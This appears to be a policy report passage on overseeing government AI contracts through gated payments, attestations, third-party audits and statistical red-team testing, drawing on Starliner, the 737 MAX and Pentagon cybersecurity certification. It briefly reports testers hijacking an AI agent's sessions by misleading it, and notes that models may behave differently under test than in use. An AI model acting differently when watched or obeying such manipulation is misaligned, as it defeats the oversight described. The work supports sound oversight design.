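On 5 June 2024 Starliner took off with two astronauts, Barry Wilmore and Sunita Williams. Five thrusters failed as it approached the space station, and for a time the crew could not fully manoeuvre it. They docked, but NASA brought the capsule home empty three months later. On the way down, one of the thrusters needed for descent failed, which left a critical system with no backup. The astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule after 286 days in space, instead of the expected ten or so. Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026) reports that investigators also found Starliner lacked required redundancy in the system that fires the rockets to leave orbit, which means NASA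 had flown astronauts in a capsule that did not meet one of its own requirements.

In February 2026 NASA published the investigation and declared the flight a Type A mishap, its most serious class. Jared Isaacman, the agency's administrator, blamed NASA as well as Boeing. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* quotes him as saying that a "limited-touch" approach to buying and managing the spacecraft had left NASA without the knowledge it needed to certify it with confidence. He has since promised closer supervision. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, he is also converting some contractor jobs back into civil service posts to rebuild NASA's engineering skills.

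NASA's inspector general reached similar conclusions in its June 2026 audit, *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. The audit found that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because the company had long experience and was reusing parts that had already flown. NASA accepted unrealistic schedules. It also did not use its limited contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator, so it never fully analysed the simulated failures.

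Because the contract had a fixed price, Boeing paid for much of this. Its extra costs have passed $2 billion, SpacePolicyOnline reports. NASA still lost money. The mishap cost it about $200 million, and it paid $17 million to bring forward SpaceX flights that were to replace Starliner's. The inspector general also questioned $127.9 million in payments to Boeing because NASA had authorised missions too early, before anyone knew whether they would fly. The audit's first recommendation was to defer milestone payments for the third Starliner mission until NASA had certified the vehicle, according to Zimmerman in *NASA’s IG*.

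In November 2025 NASA and Boeing cut the Starliner contract from six firm missions to four and made the next one a cargo flight without crew (ExecutiveGov, *NASA Sets Boeing Starliner Flight Return Plan*). By September 2026 NASA was planning to restore the fifth and sixth missions. At the end of October the cargo flight was scheduled to launch in January 2027 (Emily B, 2026, *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*). Boeing will finish redesigning the thruster valves only after that flight, and NASA hopes to fly astronauts in mid-2028. Starliner was therefore still uncertified in December 2026, nine years after the original date.

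### What the two outcomes can show

Safety requirements, gates and the type of contract can't guarantee a result. Both companies worked under the same ones, and Boeing had about 60% more money.

The comparison does less to explain why Boeing did worse. SpaceX had been flying a cargo version of its capsule to the station since 2012, so it could learn from missions that risked no lives. Steve Stich, the programme's manager, said in 2020 that NASA had also spent more time on SpaceX's newer methods than on Boeing's traditional ones. That closer scrutiny may have helped SpaceX, or SpaceX may simply have had the better design. Two companies are too few to separate these explanations.

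The fixed price can be at most part of the explanation, since SpaceX succeeded under one too. Still, a fixed price can discourage extra tests, and even the industry's own case for such contracts, *Perfecting Public-Private Partnerships* (Kim and Mangiuca, 2026), accepts that they best suit well-defined and stable requirements.

SpaceX's record doesn't prove that it met the limit of 1 in 270 either. By February 2026 it had launched 13 crewed flights for NASA without losing anyone, according to Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026). But a vehicle with a 1 in 20 chance of killing its crew on each flight would get through 13 flights about half the time. A calculated risk can also be too low, because it includes only the faults that engineers have thought of. NASA recorded in 2019 that Boeing's Starliner met the limit,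 but in 2026 Isaacman called it less reliable for crew survival than other crewed vehicles, as The Space Review reports.

The case more firmly supports putting the strictest gate before the first crewed test flight. NASA treated certification as the final test of safety, but two people had already risked their lives by then. The decision to allow their flight mattered most to them. Any test flight carries some risk because its purpose is to produce evidence, but NASA could have got much of that evidence without risking a crew by flying a third time uncrewed, as it now plans to do.

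Having two suppliers both helped and harmed NASA. It could refuse to bring the astronauts home in Starliner because it had another vehicle to send. But the agency now admits that its wish to keep two suppliers influenced its engineering decisions, especially during the mission and just after it. The wish was reasonable. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing Starliner costly but cheaper for NASA than SpaceX switch, audit says*, the inspector general found that keeping Starliner would still cost NASA less than depending on SpaceX alone. Officials who want a second supplier for good reasons should expect the same pressure when that supplier reaches a certification gate.

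### Three other ways to place the gates

Under the 25 January 2023 version of Pentagon directive 3000.09, which OpenAI's February 2026 contract cites, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development starts and again before fielding. In the first review, they consider whether the design will let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and whether there are plans for testing it. In the second, they consider whether the tests confirm that it does. Some systems are exempt, such as those that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks under human supervision, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for an urgent military need. The early review can stop a bad idea before anyone spends much on it. But between the reviews, when engineers make most of the design choices, the senior officials see nothing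 unless someone chooses to tell them.

The Federal Aviation Administration fills that gap when it approves aircraft software. Its guidance describes four reviews: one of the plans, one when about half of the design and code is ready, one when about half of the testing is done, and one at the end. The reviewers sample the work. If they find that programmers misread a requirement in the first half of the code, the company can still write the second half correctly. The agency reviews software more closely if a failure could bring down an aircraft, and it lets authorised engineers carry out some reviews on its behalf. Only part of this works for AI, because reviewers can learn little from half-trained weights about how the finished model will behave. They can still sample the training data, the security arrangements and the test plans.

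The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets builders choose between licensing routes. Under the older, two-step route, it issues a construction permit based on a preliminary design and decides on an operating licence when the plant is nearly finished. The builder can start early but may end up with a plant it cannot run, as happened at Shoreham on Long Island. The commission tightened its rules on evacuation planning after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when Shoreham was well under construction, and the county then refused to take part in an evacuation plan. The owner got its full licence in 1989, after agreeing to close the plant, which had cost about $6 billion.

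The newer combined licence covers both construction and operation. The commission approves a final design before construction and lists the inspections and tests that the plant must pass before it loads fuel. This protects the builder if the commission changes its mind at the end, but makes design changes during construction more cumbersome. Two AP1000 reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, received combined licences in 2012, and the builders later needed more than a hundred licence amendments.

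A combined licence therefore suits a design that isn't expected to change much. TerraPower, a reactor company, took the two-step route in 2024 for the first plant of a new type. A government commissioning a new AI model is in a similar position, because it can't approve a final design when the model's abilities will only appear in training. It can still borrow the list of acceptance tests from the combined licence, so that the developer knows early what final approval will require.

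### A $100 million agreement with five gates

Suppose a government commissions a model of moderate size, well below the frontier, for $100 million over 24 months. The government combines the Pentagon's early review with the aviation regulator's checks partway through the project. All the figures are invented.

| Gate | Evidence | Who decides | Share of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before training (month 4) | Samples of the filtered data; a break-in test on the computers that will hold the weights; a test plan | The programme director and a security officer, who must both agree | 15% |
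| 2. During training (month 10) | Tests of dangerous abilities on copies saved at agreed points; records of who has had access to the weights | A technical panel from outside the programme | 20% |
| 3. After post-training (month 16) | An outside assessor's results on dangerous abilities, refusals and mistaken refusals | The same panel | 25% |
| 4. Before limited use (month 20) | Tests of the whole system with its filters and tools; a drill in which staff shut it down and switch to a backup | A certifying official who does not report to the programme director | 15% |
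| 5. Before wide use (month 24) | Four months of results from a small group of real users, including complaints and wrong answers | The head of the agency, on the certifying official's advice | 25% |

Each gate is set at a point after which a mistake becomes hard to undo. Nobody can recover stolen weights, so the break-in test comes before there are any weights to steal. Gate 4 is the equivalent of NASA's crewed test flight because it exposes members of the public to the system for the first time. A certifying official therefore makes that decision instead of the technical panel. Gate 5 validates the system with real users, since only they can show whether it is useful to them.

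The payments have to give the developer a financial reason to finish. Suppose it spends $3 million a month on staff and reserved computing, or $72 million over 24 months, and another $20 million, spread evenly over the same period, on data, security and other costs. That leaves a profit of $8 million. After gate 4, it still has to spend about $15 million to earn the $25 million payment for passing gate 5. If that payment were only $10 million, the developer would save money by abandoning the pilot.

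The developer also has to finance the work between gates. Just before gate 3 it will have spent about $61 million and received $35 million, so it needs $26 million from its own funds or from someone else. A small company might not be able to raise that much. The government could add smaller payments for each piece of evidence it accepts, but it could then no longer withhold that money.

If one gate opens three months late, the delay costs $9 million, because the staff and the reserved computing cost $3 million a month whether or not anybody uses them. Who pays depends on the cause of the delay and the contract.

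- If the developer failed a security test and the price is fixed, the developer pays. Its profit of $8 million becomes a loss of $1 million.
- If the developer had sent everything on time and the reviewers were slow, the government should pay. If the contract leaves this open, a bidder who sees a one in three chance of such a delay will add $3 million to its price.
- If the cause lies outside both, such as a new kind of attack that calls for extra tests, they could pay $4.5 million each. Both then have a reason to hurry, and the developer still makes $3.5 million.
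- Under cost reimbursement, the government generally pays in all three cases.

Some of the loss is avoidable at gate 1. If computing accounts for $2 million of the $3 million monthly cost and the developer has not yet started its reservation, a three-month slip costs only $3 million. Officials should ask bidders what a flexible starting date would cost. The computing supplier will probably charge for it, but the charge may well be lower than the cost of idle machines.

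### How gates fail

Evidence often arrives late and all at once. In June 2019 the Government Accountability Office reported that NASA had let both companies delay submitting proof that they met some requirements, which left NASA's reviewers with more to do before certification. An AI developer could create the same problem by sending 3,000 pages of test results two days before gate 3. The reviewers would then have to either hold up the project, at $3 million a month, or sign off on results they had not read.

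The contract can prevent this by making evidence due in instalments and starting the review period only when the last one arrives. The government would then have 30 days to decide and would owe $100,000 for each day after that, which is the daily cost of the staff and computing. The developer could also keep working at its own risk while it waits, as long as the work is easy to reverse. For example, it might start connecting the model to a test database before gate 3 opens. It should never start training before the security test or let in real users before gate 4.

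People under pressure also accept conditions as met without enough scrutiny. The 2024 Starliner flight went ahead with technical problems that managers had judged acceptable, though nobody fully understood them. According to 24tv.ua, people in the programme had constantly believed from May 2021 onwards that they were six months from launch. WLRN's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026) reports Isaacman's view that more than 30 launch attempts had produced "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". One staff member told the investigators, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed."

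Officials can't ban waivers altogether, because some conditions turn out to be pointless, but they can make sure each waiver gets some thought. In the five-gate agreement, skipping a test that would take three months saves $9 million. If there is a 10% chance that the test would reveal a fault, skipping it makes sense only if the fault would do less than $90 million of harm. Whoever wants the waiver should have to write down the estimated chance of a fault, the estimated harm and an expiry date. Someone with no stake in the schedule should then sign the waiver. GAO found in 2018 that one person at NASA was both the crew programme's safety official and its independent safety authority, and NASA split the job in two that July.

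After an accident, too, someone outside the programme should make the decision. *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'* (Wattles, 2026) reports that NASA first let the commercial crew programme investigate its own flight and took 21 months to classify it as a serious mishap. The inspector general partly blamed ambiguous reporting rules. A contract can set a clearer rule. For example, any disclosure of a claimant's record could automatically close gate 5 until the head of the agency reopens it.

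The failure most specific to AI comes after the last gate, when the developer updates the model. An approval covers only a particular system used in a particular way. NASA's investigators traced Starliner's loss of control in 2024 to thrusters working outside the conditions engineers had qualified them for. NASA also has to certify a new rocket, Vulcan, before using it to launch astronauts in Starliner after the current rocket retires, even if the capsule stays the same. The Pentagon's directive similarly requires a new review when an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or setting change substantially.

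The certificate for an AI system should therefore identify the exact version of the model, along with its filters, tools and permitted uses. The contract can then specify which gate each kind of change returns to. A new base model would return to gate 3, and a new tool or group of users to gate 4. A small change to a filter might need only a short set of tests. But the developer should install urgent security fixes at once, because waiting for a gate could leave the public exposed to a known attack. The developer should then have the system retested within, say, five days.

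To enforce these rules, the government needs money it can withhold. By month 24 it has paid the developer the whole $100 million, so it has nothing left to withhold when the first update comes. It could keep its leverage by paying for operation month by month and stopping payment for any version that has not passed.

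## Checking that the developer complies

Officials who pay only for versions that have passed need to find out whether each one has. They can accept an attestation, which is the developer's signed statement that it complies. They can also use a third-party assessment, in which someone other than the developer or the buyer checks compliance, or have government staff do the testing.

Suppose the benefits office wants to know whether its assistant keeps claimants' records separate. The developer's engineers know the system best and could answer in a day, but their company loses money if the answer is no. An outside firm has less at stake, although it may want the developer to hire it again. Government testers have no commercial interest in the result, but the office may not employ anyone who can run the test. If its managers have already announced a launch date, they may want the assistant to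 pass as much as the developer does.

| | Attestation | Third-party assessment | Government testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | None | Depends on who chooses and pays the assessor | Independent of the developer, but not always of officials who want a launch |
| Access | Everything the developer has | Whatever the contract or the developer allows | Whatever the contract or the developer allows |
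| Skill | Highest, for the developer's own system | Varies; accreditation can set a minimum | High in a few specialist bodies, scarce in most agencies |
| Cost | Lowest | A fee for each assessment, plus preparation | Salaries and equipment, at public expense |
| Speed | Days | Weeks or months, and longer if assessors are scarce | Depends on how many testers the government employs |

Officials can also combine these methods, for instance by collecting attestations from every developer and sending inspectors to a few. The Pentagon has spent ten years looking for the right combination to check its contractors' cybersecurity.

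### Ten years of checking defence contractors

About 200,000 companies supply the Pentagon. Many hold information that is sensitive but not secret, such as engineering drawings, and foreign hackers try to steal it. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) traces the current security rules to 2016. The rules list 110 requirements that companies holding such information must meet.

At first the Pentagon accepted each company's signed statement that it met the requirements. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) describes a 2019 audit of nine contractors, which found that they were not meeting many of the requirements, including some of the most basic. Nine companies are too few to show how common the problem was, but the audit showed that a signed statement was weak evidence of compliance.

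The Pentagon then began to grade its confidence in each result. It assigned low confidence to a self-assessment, medium to a review of the company's security plan combined with an interview, and high to an on-site inspection. An AI buyer could do the same with little effort. For example, the benefits office could record "passed, low confidence" beside a result based only on the developer's word, so that later officials would know it still needed checking.

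In 2020 the Pentagon also created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. It kept the same 110 requirements for most sensitive information but changed who checked them. Companies that hold only routine contract information (Level 1) assess themselves every year against 15 requirements. For Level 2, which covers the 110, an accredited outside organisation assesses the company every three years if the information relates to defence. Government assessors check companies at Level 3, which adds 24 requirements for the most critical information. Every company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

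Suppliers objected to the first version, which would have sent assessors to most of them before they could bid. The Pentagon simplified it in 2021, which Schoemaker says cut the number of companies that would need an audit from 221,286 to 78,085. It finished the main rule in October 2024 and began a three-year rollout in November 2025. The later dates below come from *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

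| Phase | Planned start | Main change | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessment becomes a condition of award | In force |
| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Outside assessment for Level 2 | Suspended |
| 3 | November 2027 | Government assessment for Level 3 | Suspended |
| 4 | November 2028 | All covered contracts and option periods | Suspended |

### Too few assessors

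The Pentagon relied on private firms to supply the assessors. By late 2025, 92 approved organisations had 633 certified assessors between them, according to CSIS. About 80,000 contractors needed Level 2 certification, as Smith (2026) reported in *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*.

If two assessors need a week for each company and work 48 weeks a year, the 633 assessors could complete about 15,200 assessments a year. They would need more than five years to reach all 80,000 companies. Certificates last only three years, so the earliest ones would expire more than two years before the assessors finished the first round.

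GAO found that the Pentagon had not worked out what to do if the private sector fell short. Officials said leaders could issue waivers, but GAO warned frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose. By May 2026 there were 103 assessment organisations. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) quotes an IT executive's estimate that about 1% of the companies that needed Level 2 certification had it.

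On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments, four months before companies were due to need them to win contracts. Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, cited "prohibitive compliance costs" and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", MeriTalk reported. The Pentagon told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside or government certification from solicitations and existing contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Companies must still meet the 110 requirements, post their self-assessment scores and affirm their compliance, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026).

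### What the certificates cost

The Pentagon estimated in 2021 that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. Schoemaker cites a later estimate of about $14,300 a year for a company that assesses itself and $37,000 for one that gets certified. The Small Business Administration put the cost of certification far higher, at up to about $593,800 for a small firm, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

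These figures measure different things. CSIS separates the assessment fee from the cost of preparing evidence and the cost of fixing shortfalls. Only the first two are costs of checking, because a company that has to spend heavily on fixes before an assessment was presumably not meeting requirements it had already agreed to.

The Pentagon's own review also supports this. DefenseScoop reported that the review drew more than 1,100 responses. *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by the security company Hive Systems, summarises press reports on internal summaries of 997 of them. Some respondents complained about assessors' fees, but many cited software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty about which information they had to protect.

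Small firms still have serious complaints. At a congressional hearing on 18 November 2026, the head of a five-person company said he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, assessment and repairs. Witnesses also said that inconsistent labelling led companies to secure whole sets of documents when only a small part needed it, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The government could label its own documents properly, which would reduce that cost without weakening any check.

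The price matters much less for a large AI contract. The benefits office's assistant is a $50 million contract, so certification at $37,000 a year would cost its developer less than 0.1% of the contract price. Schoemaker recommends stricter checks for riskier systems, which would mean that a small supplier of low-risk software would not have to pay for the same audit as a frontier developer.

### Where CMMC stands

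Outside assessment still appears to be on hold as of December 2026, and the pause was in force at the November hearing. In late October, the Pentagon's task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Hive Systems lists clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security schemes and a possible narrower restart of Phase 2, but notes that these were options without official approval or a new deadline.

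In the meantime, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (SC Media, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is relying on self-assessments and some government-led evaluations. After ten years, the government therefore depends mainly on self-assessment, which failed its 2019 audit. Self-assessment scores reached a record high in 2026, but *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that contractors themselves doubt them.

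MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports that 78.2% of respondents to a summer survey by Redspin were still working towards certification or already had it. Redspin sells assessments, so it has a reason to report strong demand. But large contractors can also require certificates from their own suppliers, and only 23.3% of those surveyed said they were relaxing that requirement.

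An AI programme can avoid the capacity problem by counting the available assessors before it sets a deadline. A government with four frontier developers under contract needs only a few assessment teams. If it applied the same rule to every company that adapts a model for an agency, it could run short of assessors, as the Pentagon did. Davies also wants CMMC to rely less on assessments at a single point in time. The case for this is even stronger in AI, since a developer might replace a model several times before a three-year certificate expired.

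### Punishing false attestations

Attestations provide some assurance because lying to the US government about a contract can be very expensive. The False Claims Act covers anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company cannot protect itself by never checking. The falsehood must also be material, which roughly means that it could have influenced the decision to pay. An employee who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of any money recovered.

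In November 2026, the related aerospace companies ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million to settle government allegations that they had lacked required security plans and controls and had submitted inaccurate assessments. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the government did not allege any breach of the companies' systems. A company can therefore be liable for a false statement even if no hacker exploits the weakness.

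The case of MORSE Corp, a defence contractor, shows how far a self-assessment can be from the truth. According to the Justice Department, MORSE gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021, on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142, but MORSE did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* also cites the case, which MORSE settled for $4.6 million. The investigation began with an insider's lawsuit, so the government did not have to find the error on its own.

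The threat's deterrent effect depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose the benefits office's developer skips the $4 million safeguard but attests to having built it. If the government discovers this and counts the $4 million as its loss, the developer owes $12 million. Ignoring the extra penalties and the damage to its business, the developer gains on average from lying if the chance of discovery is below one in three. Even a few unannounced inspections could raise that chance enough to make lying unprofitable.

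The Act also works slowly. The claims against the ILC companies went back to January 2018, almost nine years before the settlement. The money goes to the Treasury and the whistleblower, so a claimant whose record leaked would get none of it.

The lawyers Ramish and Prince (2026) say in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that contractors' own statements will probably attract closer scrutiny now that the Pentagon has suspended outside assessments. An attestation is more useful in court if it makes specific factual claims, such as "We made 4,000 attempts on version 3.2 between 1 and 5 February, three succeeded, and we have kept the logs." If the developer instead wrote "The assistant is safe", a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the developer knew it was false, because it is an opinion.

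### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A third-party assessor has its own reason to report too favorably if the company it assesses chooses and pays it. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the customer.

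The economists randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system and left the others under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers then repeated the measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better people.

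In response, the factories cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. This is unusually strong evidence for a question of this kind because the factories that got the new system were chosen at random. But all the changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. It also dealt with quantities that a second engineer could remeasure with the same instrument, whereas two competent testers might disagree about whether an AI model's answer was harmful.

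CMMC's assessors are accredited, but each contractor still pays its own. The Pentagon may be extending a similar arrangement to accounting. Under a memo of 14 September 2026, the Pentagon is to accept an independent accounting firm's certificate in place of its own review of a contractor's business systems, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting, Fixed Pricing* (2026). This should be faster, but the Gujarat results suggest the Pentagon should at least repeat some reviews itself.

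A buyer of AI could copy most of the Gujarat design by charging the developer for the assessment, choosing the assessor from an approved list and having a second team repeat some of the tests. If the second team re-checks one report in five at random, an assessor who falsifies ten reports has an 89% chance of having at least one re-checked.

### How the aviation regulator delegated checks to Boeing

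The Federal Aviation Administration cannot employ enough engineers to examine every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and the system operated for decades while flying became much safer, but the manufacturer pays them and controls their careers.

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. During development, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail much further. The final version could act on a reading from a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings set it off on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

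The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that the regulator did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing had presented the software as an extension of an existing system, and the regulator's engineers did not learn enough about later changes to it. In a settlement with prosecutors, Boeing also admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the officials who set pilot training requirements.

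A congressional investigation found that 39% of the authorised employees who responded to a 2016 Boeing survey had felt undue pressure. In 2020 Congress required the regulator to approve each authorised employee and banned companies from interfering with their work. The survey does not show that this pressure caused the crashes, and the regulator's poor understanding of MCAS may have mattered more.

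The regulator checked an outdated version of the aircraft because its engineers had not kept track of Boeing's changes. An AI office could make the same mistake if it reviewed a model in March and did not know that the developer gave the model new tools in April. Anyone who checks on the government's behalf should therefore see the developer's full record of changes.

### What AI vendors write about themselves

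More than 300 public bodies, mostly American cities, counties and states, use a standard form called the AI FactSheet to question companies that want to sell them AI. The form has 23 open-ended questions about a system's purpose, data, performance and oversight. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who write or read them. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3.

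Vendors answered best when describing what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score on that question. They were much vaguer about how the products worked. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, and some vendors wrote only that they had used proprietary methods or "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, and most of these named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. None of the vendors that gave results had used a public dataset that a buyer could have tried for itself.

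The interviews suggest why. The coalition of governments that runs the scheme publishes many completed forms in a searchable catalogue, so vendors treated them partly as advertising. Vendors also worried about lawsuits and about helping competitors. The coalition mainly checked whether vendors had filled in the form, not whether the answers were accurate. Some public officials were not interested in technical details, and others lacked the training to interpret them.

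Vendors would probably disclose more in a confidential document that a contract required. The FactSheet is still somewhat useful for starting a conversation. One official said that a vendor had answered more openly because it trusted the agency not to treat the form as a trap. Similarly, the documents that federal agencies request under M-26-04 can help an agency decide what to ask next, but somebody still has to check the answers.

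### What outsiders can check in an AI system

Assessors can test a model's outputs, inspect the developer's records and working practices, or examine the model itself. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that testers who only send questions and read answers will miss a lot. The access an assessor needs depends on the requirement being checked.

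| Requirement | Most useful check | Why an easier check falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant refuses specified requests | Test the outputs of the launch version | Records show only the attacks the developer thought of |
| The model lacks dangerous knowledge | Test the model without its filters, and try to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning | A model can refuse to answer a question that it could answer |
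| The developer filtered the pretraining data | Inspect samples of the data and the filter's code | Outputs cannot show which documents the developer removed |
| The developer protects the weights | Attempt a break-in, read access logs and interview staff | Outputs reveal nothing about who can copy the files |
| The developer reports incidents on time | Compare internal logs with the reports it sent | The reports omit whatever the developer left out |

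Testing outputs is the easiest of these to arrange, because the developer can give the assessor an account without revealing how the model works. It is also the closest to what a claimant would experience. But if the assistant refuses a request, the assessor cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model itself or from a separate filter, which someone who stole the model would not have to use.

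Records and interviews cover what the developer does rather than what the model does. An assessor might ask an engineer to show who could copy the model's weights on a particular day, then compare the answer with the written policy. Interviewing junior staff without their managers present also helps, since people who know about a problem may not want to raise it in a meeting.

Developers are most reluctant to share their models' weights. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first central AI office, said the government could do much more with a model's weights than with access to the model alone. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, an Anthropic official replied, "we do not share our model weights". The company has a good reason to refuse, because sharing the weights creates another copy that someone could steal.

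A compromise is to let assessors work on the developer's own computers. They can then switch off filters, read the model's intermediate reasoning and fine-tune a temporary copy without taking anything off-site. But the developer could watch what they test and prepare for the same questions next time. The contract should therefore let the assessors keep their test questions private and require the developer to delete its records of the session.

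### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose the benefits office accepts at most one disclosure in 1,000 attempts. A tester makes n attempts, finds no disclosures and wants to know how much this proves. If each attempt independently has probability p of causing a disclosure, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ.

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

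(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3 and the upper bound is about 3/n. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. By the same rule, NASA would have needed about 810 flights without a loss to confirm its limit of 1 in 270.

One failure raises the number of attempts needed to about 4,750, and two failures raise it to about 6,300. As with retests, the tester has to choose the number of attempts and the pass mark beforehand. Reviewing the answers often takes a modest amount of time. If a reviewer needs two minutes to judge each answer, 3,000 answers take 100 hours.

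The rule works only if the attempts resemble real use. Suppose that 2% of claimants' messages include an uploaded letter, and the assistant discloses a record in 10% of those cases but never otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 0.2%, twice the limit. A tester who uploads no letters would find no failures in 3,000 attempts, or even in three million. With 10,000 messages a day, the assistant would still disclose about 20 claimants' records daily. If the 3,000 attempts had included letters as often as real messages do, the assistant would have had only about a 1 in 400 chance of completing them without a disclosure.

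The attempts must also be independent. Suppose a tester invents 30 tricks and words each one in 100 ways, making 3,000 attempts. If the assistant responds the same way to every wording of a trick, only 30 of those attempts are independent, and the upper bound is about 10%.

The office can fix part of this by sampling attempts from real messages, with claimants' details removed. That works for honest mistakes but not for attacks, because attackers look for whatever the assistant handles worst and repeat it. To test for attacks, the office also needs skilled people who change their approach as they learn. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

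### Government testing of frontier models

The US and UK governments both have institutes that test frontier models, and both rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily. In August 2024 the US institute, now called CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year it tested models from both companies jointly with its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute. UK law does not require companies to submit models for testing.

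The companies' own accounts suggest that these testers find real faults. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two unknown weaknesses in its ChatGPT Agent product. The testers could take control of a user's session about half the time by combining these weaknesses with a trick that misled the AI. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. OpenAI had also given the British institute a version of its system without some safeguards and let testers read the reasoning of its safety monitor. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

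These accounts support giving testers deep access, but the companies chose what to publish. A voluntary agreement also gives the government little protection in a dispute, since a company can decline to submit its next model.

Under Executive Order 14409, the US order of June 2026 on testing before release, classified cyber assessments are voluntary for developers. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it cannot make a private company hand over a model unless a law gives the president that power. An agency that wants a binding right to test a model before release therefore has to put that right in the contract.

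### The auditors promised in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators without waiting for other companies. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same.

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reported that it is not legally enforceable. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

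An embedded evaluator could solve the aviation regulator's problem, because someone who works beside the engineers every day will hear about changes early. But an evaluator who depends on the company for pay, access and a desk may come under the same pressure as Boeing's authorised employees. The Gujarat experiment suggests that a body outside the company could guard against this by choosing and paying the evaluators, moving them between companies and having others repeat part of their work.

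The evaluators must also be free to tell the government what they find. A confidentiality agreement could prevent them from reporting a serious fault to the agency that uses the model. An agency that buys from one of these companies could write the promise into the contract and give evaluators the right to see unreleased versions and report directly to the agency. It could then withhold payment if the company shut the evaluators out, and the False Claims Act would apply if the company knowingly lied about their findings to get paid.

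## Changing a requirement after work has begun

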